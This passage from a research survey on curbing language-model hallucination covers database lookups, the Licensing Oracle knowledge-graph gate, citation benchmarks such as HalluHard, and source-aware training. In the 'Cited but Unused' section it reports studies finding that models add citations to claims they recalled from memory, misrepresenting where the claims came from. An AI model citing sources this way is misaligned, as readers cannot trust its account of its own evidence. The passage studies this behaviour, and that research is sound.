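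At the other three sizes, retrieval scored slightly higher than KARLA on biographies, but KARLA made about a third more claims. On PopQA, KARLA led by more than 20 points at every size. The researchers had replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with full Wikipedia titles, which made the right entity easier to find than it would be in real users' questions.

Before the model starts writing, the software identifies the people and things in the prompt and adds a short description of each from the database. For the smallest model, FActScore was 24.5 with lookups but no descriptions, 23.2 with descriptions but failing lookups, and 53.0 with both. To choose a sensible query, a model needs to identify what kind of thing it is writing about. It may be able to look up the population of Paris without a description, but it can't choose a query about 9-hydroxyrisperidone if it doesn't recognise the name as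 a drug.

Crespin and colleagues also tested whether the model follows the database when the two disagree. They gave 400 entities the facts of other entities of the same type, so that Bulgaria, for example, had Slovakia's leader and population. Without any further training, KARLA gave the altered answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions. The retrieval model did so for 87.3%, and for only 77.8% of questions about the best-known entities. When asked what the people of Bulgaria are called, it answered "Bulgarians" despite the altered fact in its prompt.

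An operator can correct an answer immediately by editing one database entry, but the model will also repeat a wrong entry. Zhou and colleagues found that models often repeat false passages in a prompt, and KARLA's training is designed to strengthen this dependence on supplied text.

### What a lookup tells the reader

If an LMLM answered the visitor to Sweden, it might find Vänern's rank in its database, and the software could show the entry. A lookup of the year the boat entered service would probably find nothing, so the software could warn that 1934 came from the model's memory or was a guess. The 9:40 departure time came from the leaflet and needed no lookup. If the software marked only retrieved values, that time would look the same as a year the model had invented without querying the database.

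The mark also applies only to the value. The model chooses the entity and the relation, and if two people share a name, it may retrieve a correct birth date for the wrong one. The 4-billion-weight version of KARLA chose the right entity and relation in 91.0% of YAGO lookups on new paragraphs written in the same way as its training text. If the database holds several values, such as a list of awards, the software picks one at random.

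The words around a correctly retrieved value can still make the claim false. A model could retrieve the place where Napoleon died and write that he was born there. In KARLA's test paragraphs from YAGO, the database supplied 22% of the tokens and the model had to write the rest. Catching this error requires checking the finished claim, as Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle does.

The designs also differ in how reliable their sources are. A model extracted the values in the Cornell team's first database from Wikipedia, and that model can make mistakes. Co-LMLM stores the original words with a link to their document, so a reader can check them in context. The reliability of a YAGO entry depends on the quality of the knowledge base.

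### What remains untested at scale

The largest language model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained with masked facts has 382 million weights. KARLA's largest model has 8 billion, but it had already memorised facts before it learned to use lookups. Neither team tested the method on a frontier model, and Feldman and colleagues describe their experiments as modest in scale.

A larger model may need some facts in its weights to reason well, and tests on models that barely beat chance can't show whether it does. Crespin and colleagues argue that a model uses knowledge from pretraining to decide what to look up, so removing too much of that knowledge could make its lookups worse. They leave questions that need several linked lookups to future work.

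None of these studies measured abstention. A failed lookup would be a natural point to say "I don't know", but the Cornell models continue after the word "unknown", and KARLA falls back on memory. If a system declined after every failed lookup, it would lose the correct answers it could have recalled, and the published results don't show how many.

It is also unclear how well the design would work after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Co-LMLM finds facts by comparing its current activations with those stored in the index. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, so they may no longer match the stored ones. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the index as an open problem.

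## The Licensing Oracle: releasing only claims a knowledge graph supports

A model that fetches facts from a database can still put a correct value into a false sentence. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use a gate to check claims after the model has written them. The gate releases an answer only if every claim in it appears in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples. They report that the gate let no false answers through, and call it "necessary and sufficient" for preventing hallucinations about structured facts.

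### From a sentence to a verdict

The main graph holds 118,047 triples about 9,538 US rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant part of the graph, adds it to the prompt, and has a language model write an answer. A smaller network called GLiNER picks out the names in the answer, and the software turns each claim into a triple. It then checks whether the graph contains the triple and whether the triple breaks any of the graph's rules. If a claim fails either check, the user receives "I don't know". The software also logs the facts or rules behind each decision.

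Suppose the model writes that the Colorado River is 2,334 km long. This claim as a triple is (Colorado River, length, 2,334,000 metres). The graph contains this triple, which breaks no rule, so the gate releases the sentence and logs the matching entry. If the model writes 3,000 km, the graph has no matching triple, so the gate returns "I don't know". The gate doesn't correct the answer, although the right length is in the graph.

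The paper lists seven rules. For example, a river's source must be higher than its mouth, its length must be positive, and its tributaries must be rivers. A length of 3,000 km satisfies all seven, so the rules alone would not catch the false claim. The software applies the rules only to claims already in the graph, so they can catch only errors in the graph itself. For instance, the graph puts the Colorado's source at 2,743 metres. If someone had mistakenly entered 3,000 metres for its mouth, a model's claim repeating that figure would match the graph, but the elevation rule would block it.

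A badly chosen rule can also block true claims. For a second graph, about philosophers, Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest checking claims of influence against the philosophers' dates, for example by checking that their lifetimes overlap. A rule that required an overlap would reject the claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who lived some 1,500 years later.

One failed claim blocks the whole answer. If the answer about the boat in Sweden went through a gate whose graph covered only lakes, the gate would withhold Vänern's rank, which it could confirm, along with the departure time and the year. Longer answers are more likely to be blocked. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being in the graph, an answer with ten claims would get through only 35% of the time.

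### The comparison with training and retrieval

Ackermann and Emanuilov compared the gate with three existing models used without further training or retrieval, two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3-4B, and a retrieval system that put five relevant passages in the prompt.

| System | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 1,767 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 6,100 | 50.1% |
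| Gemma 3-4B | 7,839 | 1,310 | 16.7% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to recall facts | 17,725 | 1,499 | 8.5% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 1,527 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with retrieved passages | 23,781 | 21,279 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the gate | 16,626 | 14,808 | 89.1% |

These are single runs on different numbers of questions, so small differences mean little. The retrieval system even answered more questions than the 17,726 in the dataset the paper describes.

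The fine-tuning results are especially hard to interpret. Gemma's accuracy fell to 8.5% after it was trained on the whole dataset, even though it was apparently tested on the same questions. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, according to the paper. A score well below chance on questions a model has already seen is more likely to come from a fault in the training or the answer format than from a general limit of fine-tuning. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that other training settings might have reduced the drop.

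The researchers trained a model to abstain by replacing incorrect answers in its training data with "I don't know". The model's abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, was 56.7%. They call this close to chance, which they put at 50%. But a model that abstained at random would have a precision equal to the share of questions that called for abstention, which the paper doesn't report.

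The comparison also lacks a version with graph retrieval but no gate. The gated model receives the graph's facts before it answers, so retrieval could account for nearly all of the 89.1% accuracy.

### What the perfect scores measure

| Measure | Definition | Gate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all questions | 89.1% |
| Abstention precision | Abstentions where the graph did not support the claim, as a share of all abstentions | 100% |
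| False-answer rate on non-entailed claims | Wrong answers as a share of questions where the graph supports no answer | 0% |
| Licensed answer accuracy | Correct answers as a share of released answers, on questions where the graph supports an answer | 100% |
| Rule-violation rejection | Rejected claims as a share of all claims that break a rule | 50% |

The perfect abstention precision follows almost directly from the design. The gate abstains when a claim isn't in the graph, which is also the condition for counting an abstention as appropriate. Withholding a true fact that is missing from the graph would therefore count as appropriate too. The false-answer rate is also close to zero by design, and the paper doesn't report how many questions that rate covers.

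Both scores depend on the evaluation's assumption that claim extraction is perfect. Nobody measured how accurate the extraction was. The published pseudocode loops through the extracted claims and releases the answer if none fails, so if GLiNER finds no claims in an answer, the answer reaches the user unchecked.

A claim can also match the graph without answering the question. If a user asks how long the Colorado River in Texas is and the model answers 2,334 km, the gate could match the claim to the longer Colorado River and release it. Ackermann and Emanuilov list such ambiguous names among the gate's limitations.

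The 50% score for rule violations means the gate rejected only half of the claims that broke a rule. The paper presents this as successful detection, without explaining the failures or giving the number of claims.

### Errors or abstentions

The gate did not answer 1,818 of 16,626 questions (10.9%) correctly. The paper doesn't say whether these were errors or abstentions, but its other measures suggest abstentions. Licensed answer accuracy of 100% rules out wrong answers on questions that the graph supports, and a false-answer rate of 0% rules them out on the rest. If both figures describe the same run, all 1,818 must be abstentions. Ackermann and Emanuilov also wrote in December that every answer the gate permitted was correct. However, the original paper describes 89.1% as the accuracy of claims that the graph supports, which would imply errors. Resolving this conflict would require checking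 the gate's answers.

If they were abstentions, the gate would have answered "I don't know" about as often as the retrieval system, which could not abstain, answered wrongly (10.5% of its questions). The gate would have lost almost no correct answers, but the test could hardly have revealed such a loss, because the questions and the graph came from the same data and a correct answer would normally have a matching triple. Users also ask about facts that the graph lacks, and the loss of usefulness depends on how often they do.

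### Testing "necessary and sufficient"

Showing that the gate is necessary would require ruling out every other method, but the experiment compared it with only a few. The paper acknowledges that other architectural approaches remain possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a question-and-answer database that also avoids hallucination, without a gate that checks generated text.

The argument that the gate is sufficient is stronger, but it holds only under strict conditions. The extractor must find every claim and translate it correctly, the graph must be accurate, and each name must be matched to the right entity. Each claim must also fit into a single triple, because the gate can't check a conclusion that combines several facts. It also can't handle facts that change over time. Under these conditions the gate will release no false claims, but the same is true of a system that releases nothing.

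The second experiment tested the method under largely the same conditions. It used 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which others. Accuracy was 89.0%, and the scores for abstention precision and false answers were again perfect. This shows that the software can work with another graph, but influence between named people is also easy to express as triples.

### True claims that the graph lacks

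The rivers graph averages about 12 triples per river, and some of these describe other things, such as states and counties. The graph must therefore omit many facts, and the gate blocks these just as it blocks invented claims.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) formally defines two policies: a closed-world check accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while an open-world check rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. The gate releases answers by the closed-world rule. Its reply of "I don't know" avoids calling the claim false, but the user can't tell whether the graph contradicts the claim or lacks the information to support it. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopedic knowledge stored in a language model, separates these cases with three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient.

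Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that more search within the same graph cannot solve the problem. Two worlds could have identical graphs that omit where the Virgin River ends, even though the river flows into the Colorado in only one of them. A rule that uses only the graph must treat the claim that it flows into the Colorado the same way in both worlds, so it will either block the claim where it is true or release it where it is false.

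Li and Song suggest making unsupported answers less probable instead of removing them. Each answer has a cost E, which is low if the graph supports it and high if the graph contradicts it. The new probability is proportional to

model's probability × e^(−λE)

The constant λ sets how much weight the graph gets. The following example, a request to name a tributary of the Colorado, uses λ = 1 and invented probabilities and costs.

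| Answer | What the graph contains | Model's probability | Cost | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green River | Flows into the Colorado | 30% | 0 | 57% |
| Virgin River | Nothing | 60% | 1 | 42% |
| Ohio River | Flows into the Mississippi | 10% | 3 | 1% |

The strict gate would allow only the Green River. The softer rule would keep the Virgin River, a real tributary, as a candidate that the system could look up elsewhere, but it would also keep an invented river that the graph doesn't mention. Li and Song's work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how this trade-off would work in practice.

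Another option is to fill the gaps in the graph, but this is difficult to do reliably. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system that searches text for evidence of a missing link and abstains if it finds none. Between 15% and 21% of the links it added exactly matched the reference, compared with 3% to 14% for a system that had a language model supply missing links from memory. It had no statistically detectable loss of correct answers. Exact matching may reject some valid links, but a gate that relied on these additions would probably release many false claims.

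### A filter with a formal reference

The gate is a filter, although Ackermann and Emanuilov present it as an architectural solution built into the generative process. Their pseudocode lets the model finish its answer before checking anything, and their December paper places the gate outside the transformer, so the network stays the same. The gate differs from most filters in using a database instead of a confidence score.

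That difference matters for errors that a model repeats every time. Semantic entropy can't detect them, but the gate blocks any claim that isn't in the graph, regardless of the model's confidence. An operator can also use the gate with a model that returns only text, and can correct a fact without retraining the model. In Zhao and colleagues' models, by contrast, the network itself learned when to look facts up.

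The log identifies the entry that supports a released claim, but not whether the model used it.

### Combining an instruction with a gate

Many questions have no suitable knowledge graph. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, uses a gate that instead combines three signals, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. The composite version adds an instruction for the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, and withholds the answer if either the model or the gate abstains.

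Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 handmade questions. The supplied text contained an answer to ten of them. In the other 40, the evidence was missing, conflicting or merely related, or the question pressed the model to answer without evidence. The table shows how often each version hallucinated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
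| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate, but the instruction alone reduced the hallucination rate to 0% on the two stronger models. On GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions. The instruction also led each of the stronger models to decline one of the ten answerable questions.

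For both stronger models, the gate alone failed on 70% of the questions with conflicting sources. The models picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words from the text, so all three signals looked good.

A separate test gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. The gate is therefore useful for a model that follows instructions poorly. But the test favours the gate, because C is always 0 without a text, which pushes S towards abstention. The composite needs about 22 model calls per question, which is a lot of computation for results that an instruction nearly matched on the stronger models.

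### Labelling claims by origin

A check is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar examine agents, systems in which a language model calls external tools and acts on the results. They argue that passing a claim through a tool gives no additional reason to believe it. Suppose an agent generates the claim that a task may be risky and calls a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the software records this as an observation. One generated claim now serves as evidence for another, although neither is based on an observation.

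Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce claims, and the software should never record these as observations.

They prove that circular support is unavoidable if a system treats all tool results as observations and lets generated claims affect how far it trusts other claims. They describe this result as "architectural, not empirical", and they didn't measure how often circular support happens or how much harm it does. They also assume that only observations and validated rules can justify a claim. A second model's agreement can still be useful evidence, because different models often make different mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found. The argument therefore supports keeping generated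 claims separate from observations, but not dismissing a second model's agreement.

The rivers graph shows why labelling the tool may not be enough. A language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and some measurements missing from DBpedia. A query that returns one of these values would still count as an observation. If the same model later repeated its own wrong estimate of a river's discharge, the gate would find a match and release it. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this possible circularity and recommend testing the gate on sources that people have checked.

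The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends keeping different sources of evidence distinguishable when a system stores a conclusion or acts on it. In the rivers graph, each triple would need a label showing its source. The gate could then release a length from DBpedia as a supported fact and attach a warning to a discharge figure that a model supplied.

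## Citations: whether they show where a claim came from

AI search engines and research assistants usually add citations to present their claims as grounded. The software numbers the retrieved passages in the prompt, and the model puts a passage's number after each sentence it writes. Some systems instead look for sources after the model has answered.

Suppose an answer says that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden and cites an encyclopedia article. The article may not exist, or it may discuss only the lake's fish. It may also support the claim even though the model wrote the sentence from memory and then chose an article that agreed. A reader can check for the first two problems by opening the article, but can't tell from it whether the model used it to write the sentence.

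### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether the sources a language model cites exist and support its claims. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. In programming, where citations are rare, the benchmark tests for invented packages and functions instead.

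For each of the other three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini searched for each cited source, read its text where possible, and judged the reference and the content separately. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either check, so a true claim with the wrong source also counted. On about 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 97% of the time for references and 88% of the time for content.

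In one example, the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test was cited for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says the reference answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

The table gives the error rates for research questions. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Either error | Right source, unsupported content |
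|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude's content errors fell much less than its reference errors. This is true in relative terms, since search removed 82% of reference errors and 65% of content errors. But content errors fell further in percentage points, by 54 compared with 32.

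The results for GPT-5.2 are stronger evidence that search isn't enough. The share of its claims that cited the right source but misreported its content was 47.2% without search and 46.2% with it, even though search gave the model more real sources to cite.

Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Claude's lower error rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that were easier to open.

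Search reduced hallucinations about as much on medical questions as on research questions, but it helped much less on legal ones. On legal questions, Claude's hallucination rate fell only from 44.8% to 33.0%, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Averaged over all four subjects, the rates with search were 30.2% for Claude and 38.2% for GPT-5.2. A copy of the *HalluHard* website from May 2026 still lists these two configurations as the strongest.

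The researchers chose difficult questions, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Half of the research questions, for example, came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The three-turn design also let the researchers measure repeated errors, which single questions can't show. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answers reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model treats its own earlier text as a source.

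Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a preprint by Stanford and Yale researchers, quotes one company on "eliminating" hallucinations and another on "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025. The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them before the tests, according to *AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford HAI, one of the institutes involved.

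LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites published tests in which two specialised legal tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The tests date from May 2024, so they don't show how well today's versions work.

HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from this study, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The Stanford rates are per question, while HalluHard's are per claim over three turns.

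### Testing whether the model used the passage

A citation can pass both of these checks and still misrepresent where the claim came from, which Wallat and others (2025) call post-rationalisation. A reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true may not mind if the passage supports it, because the passage is evidence either way. The claim's origin matters when the passage and the model's memory disagree. If the boat company moved its departure from 9:40 to 10:15, a model that relied on memory could still write 9:40 and cite the new leaflet.

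Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used such disagreements as a test. They gave each model 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and asked for answers with citations. The software then looked for a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked the question again.

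The researchers classed a claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original value. For example, when the software changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. But when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

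The table shows results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The last two columns give AUROCs for two ways of detecting claims from memory. The first checks whether the passages support the claim, and the second compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Support check | Probability comparison |
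|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages. The citations for claims from memory were all wrong, because the software had removed the original value from every passage. A citation marker was therefore almost no help in telling whether the model had used the passage.

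In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B produces citations by giving it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, they found that the model generates citations by shallow rules that run in parallel with the process that generates the answer. That would explain why a model can add a citation to a claim it recalled from training.

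### How much the measured rate depends on the edit

The rates in the table come from edits that moved dates by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of two to five years, the share of claims from memory fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The small edits give the better estimate, because answering from memory is reasonable when the edited date is absurd.

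Even those edits only measure which source the model follows when the passage conflicts with its memory. In an ordinary answer the two usually agree, and the model may draw on both. A model might have used the original passage but rejected the altered one, or answered from memory at first and then followed the altered passage. The test therefore can't show where any one original claim came from.

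Abbas and colleagues also found a flaw in their early results. Their first version left passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" after the software had changed it in the text. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Wallat and colleagues had earlier used a different test and reported post-rationalisation in 12% to 57% of citations. They inserted a statement that the model had already written into an unrelated passage, then checked whether the model cited that passage. The 57% figure comes from a condition designed to provoke post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduces this test and adds a control that the original lacked. It also notes that the papers on three search agents, which were all trained with rewards for correct final answers, report answer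 quality but not how many citations are faithful.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, which repeated the altered value but included a warning that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with citations, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as coming from the passages. The smaller Qwen models almost never included a warning, and Llama did so in fewer than 1% of its cases.

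### Why detection falls short

The support check uses an entailment model, a small network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Its AUROCs were all close to 0.5, and three other entailment models did little better. Abbas and colleagues argue that any support check must fail, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

That argument applies to ordinary use, where the passages do agree, but it doesn't explain this result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages and for none of the 35 claims that came from memory, so a text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The experiment shows that these entailment models fail to detect wrong numbers, which is a serious weakness in a tool for checking citations.

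The probability comparison runs the network over the same answer with and without the passages, and measures how much the entropy changes at the disputed number. If the model had already learned the value in training, the passages change its prediction very little. This method needs two runs and no extra answers, but it requires token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were almost useless, so a detector that monitors the output during generation would miss the difference.

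The comparison had an average AUROC of 0.79, but it was weakest for the two models that relied on memory most. The software was also given the number to examine. When it had to scan every number in the answer instead, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The main difficulty is that the signal measures what a model knows rather than what it used to make a claim. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them and relied on memory for 29. The AUROC on these 220 claims was 0.65.

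Flagging suspicious citations therefore didn't pay when both kinds of mistake had the same cost. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false flag, flags are worthwhile only when the share that are correct exceeds

1 / (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct, and the best result for any model was 45%. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false flag, more than 25% must be correct. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than 7.4% for the other models.

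These results cover only numbers and dates in answers from open models with up to 14 billion weights. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the cases because the second answer gave neither value. They didn't test detectors that read the network's attention or hidden states, which might contain information that its output probabilities lack.

When a model queries a database while writing, software can record each value as it enters the text. This avoids part of the problem with ordinary citations, where the only record is a number that the model wrote.

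### Training a model to name the document it learned from

Retrieval does not identify the source of a fact that the model recalls from its weights. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to name the training document that such a fact came from. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters of each surname in it.

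The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with the document's identifier after each answer. They tested it on the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only during pretraining. The software restricted the model to identifiers that appeared in the training data, so it couldn't cite a document that didn't exist.

The position of the identifier in the training text strongly affected how often the model cited the right source. When the identifier appeared only at the start or end of a document, the model learned the facts but rarely cited the right source. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the whole document and not to the separate facts. Citation improved when the identifier followed every sentence. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and put the right document first for 47.3% of those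 answers, so it gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42% of all questions.

Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the identifier only at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it did less damage but made answers longer. Training also required several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

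Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and added fictional documents that the model couldn't have seen before. They used titles as identifiers. Simply adding each title to the end of its document worked poorly, so they generated training examples in two directions:

- **From source to fact.** A question names a document and asks about something in it. For the boat leaflet, this could be "According to *Summer Boats on Vänern*, when does the boat leave Lidköping?"
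- **From fact to source.** The software groups related passages from several documents, and a language model writes a question whose answer combines them. The answer puts the right title after each claim, so the training example might say that the boat leaves at 9:40 and then name the leaflet.

These examples added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million. The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B and for GPT-4.1 with three example answers in its prompt. Citation precision is the share of citations that supported the claim or matched the reference document.

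| Documents | Fine-tuning only | Title added at the end | Both directions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

Wikipedia titles are often just the name of the subject, so they are easy to guess. The method made a large difference outside Wikipedia, but roughly seven in ten of the trained model's citations were still wrong by these measures. For scientific papers and fictional documents, the test accepted only one source per question, so it may have rejected some citations that did support the answer.

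The comparison with GPT-4.1 is uneven because the researchers couldn't restrict that model to titles in the collection, and a language model had written some of the web page titles for the study. GPT-4.1 had no way to learn those titles, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its ability to cite. It also gave far more correct answers than Qwen did on all three tests it took.

Both directions contributed to the improvement. On scientific papers, precision was 23.6% with source-to-fact examples alone, 30.8% with fact-to-source examples alone, and 32.6% with both. When the researchers varied the amount of synthetic text for the fictional documents, citations were still improving when that text was 16 times the size of the original collection.

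Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model was only guessing titles that sounded right. In a version trained only on the fictional documents, more than 90% of the statements had at least one wrong title that was closer in meaning than the correct one. Precision was 55.9% where the right title was easy to guess and 40.0% where it was hardest to guess, so the model had learned some real links between facts and titles.

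A model can remember a document's title without being able to cite it for an answer. After repeated training on documents with their titles at the end, one model could name the title for 74.6% of documents when given the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given just the question and its own answer. For the model trained in both directions, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

Citations from memory were better than citations from retrieval when the search returned poor passages, and worse when it returned good ones. A system that combined the two generally did best. Such a system could also help with the answers that Abbas and colleagues studied, because it could cite a training document for a recalled fact instead of a retrieved passage it hadn't used.

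However, neither study tested whether the named document caused the answer. In the collections of invented facts, a correct citation does identify where the model learned the fact, because the fact appears nowhere else. But Vänern's rank appears in many documents, and a model trained this way would name one that supports the claim, which may not be one it learned the fact from. The model also still writes its answer before the title, so it could recall a suitable title separately from the fact.

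### Text that carries a trace of the computation

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tried to make the text itself carry evidence of how a network reached its answer. The August study used two very small networks, one with 12,648 weights and a transformer with 546,088. They did arithmetic with four numbers between 0 and 15, and every calculation had to pass through two intermediate values:

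z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. If an experimenter replaces z₂ with 12, z₃ becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. The two runs reach the same answer through different internal values, so no one could tell from the answer alone which run produced it.

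Trusted software recorded the value of z₂ during each run and protected the record with a cryptographic code, so that later changes could be detected. The verified value then influenced the wording of a short report. Each report had 24 places where any of eight words would fit, such as "Here" or "Now" at the start of a sentence. At each place, each value of z₂ made a different four of the eight words slightly more likely. A single word is almost no evidence of the value, but a detector could identify it from the pattern across eight reports.

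Belay ran 128 pairs of calculations, then repeated the test with a separate sealed set. The two calculations in each pair had the same inputs and answer but different values of z₂. For both networks, the detector identified the right value in every pair.

Belay is a proof of concept on arithmetic in small systems built for the purpose. It set the meanings of the intermediate values in advance, trained the networks to produce them, and gave the networks no way to bypass them. The reports followed a fixed template with interchangeable words. The method also depends on honest recording, because anyone who controls the recording software and its secret key could attach the wrong pattern.

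Belay also trained three transformers only to give the right answer, without telling them which intermediate values to use. All three learned the task perfectly, but probes of the one examined found no suitable internal state to record. This problem is much harder in a language model. For the wording to show whether the 9:40 departure came from the leaflet or from memory, a developer would first have to find an internal state that reliably differs between the two.

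## How far frontier models have cut confident errors, 2025 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used small or old models. The assistants that most people use are much larger, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced an architectural marker of epistemic status in any of them. These models therefore show how far scale and training can reduce confident errors without such a marker. Explanations for any reduction are partly guesswork, because developers disclose little. The commentator Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, describes its data and training methods only in general terms.

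### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. Two tests of recalled facts, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

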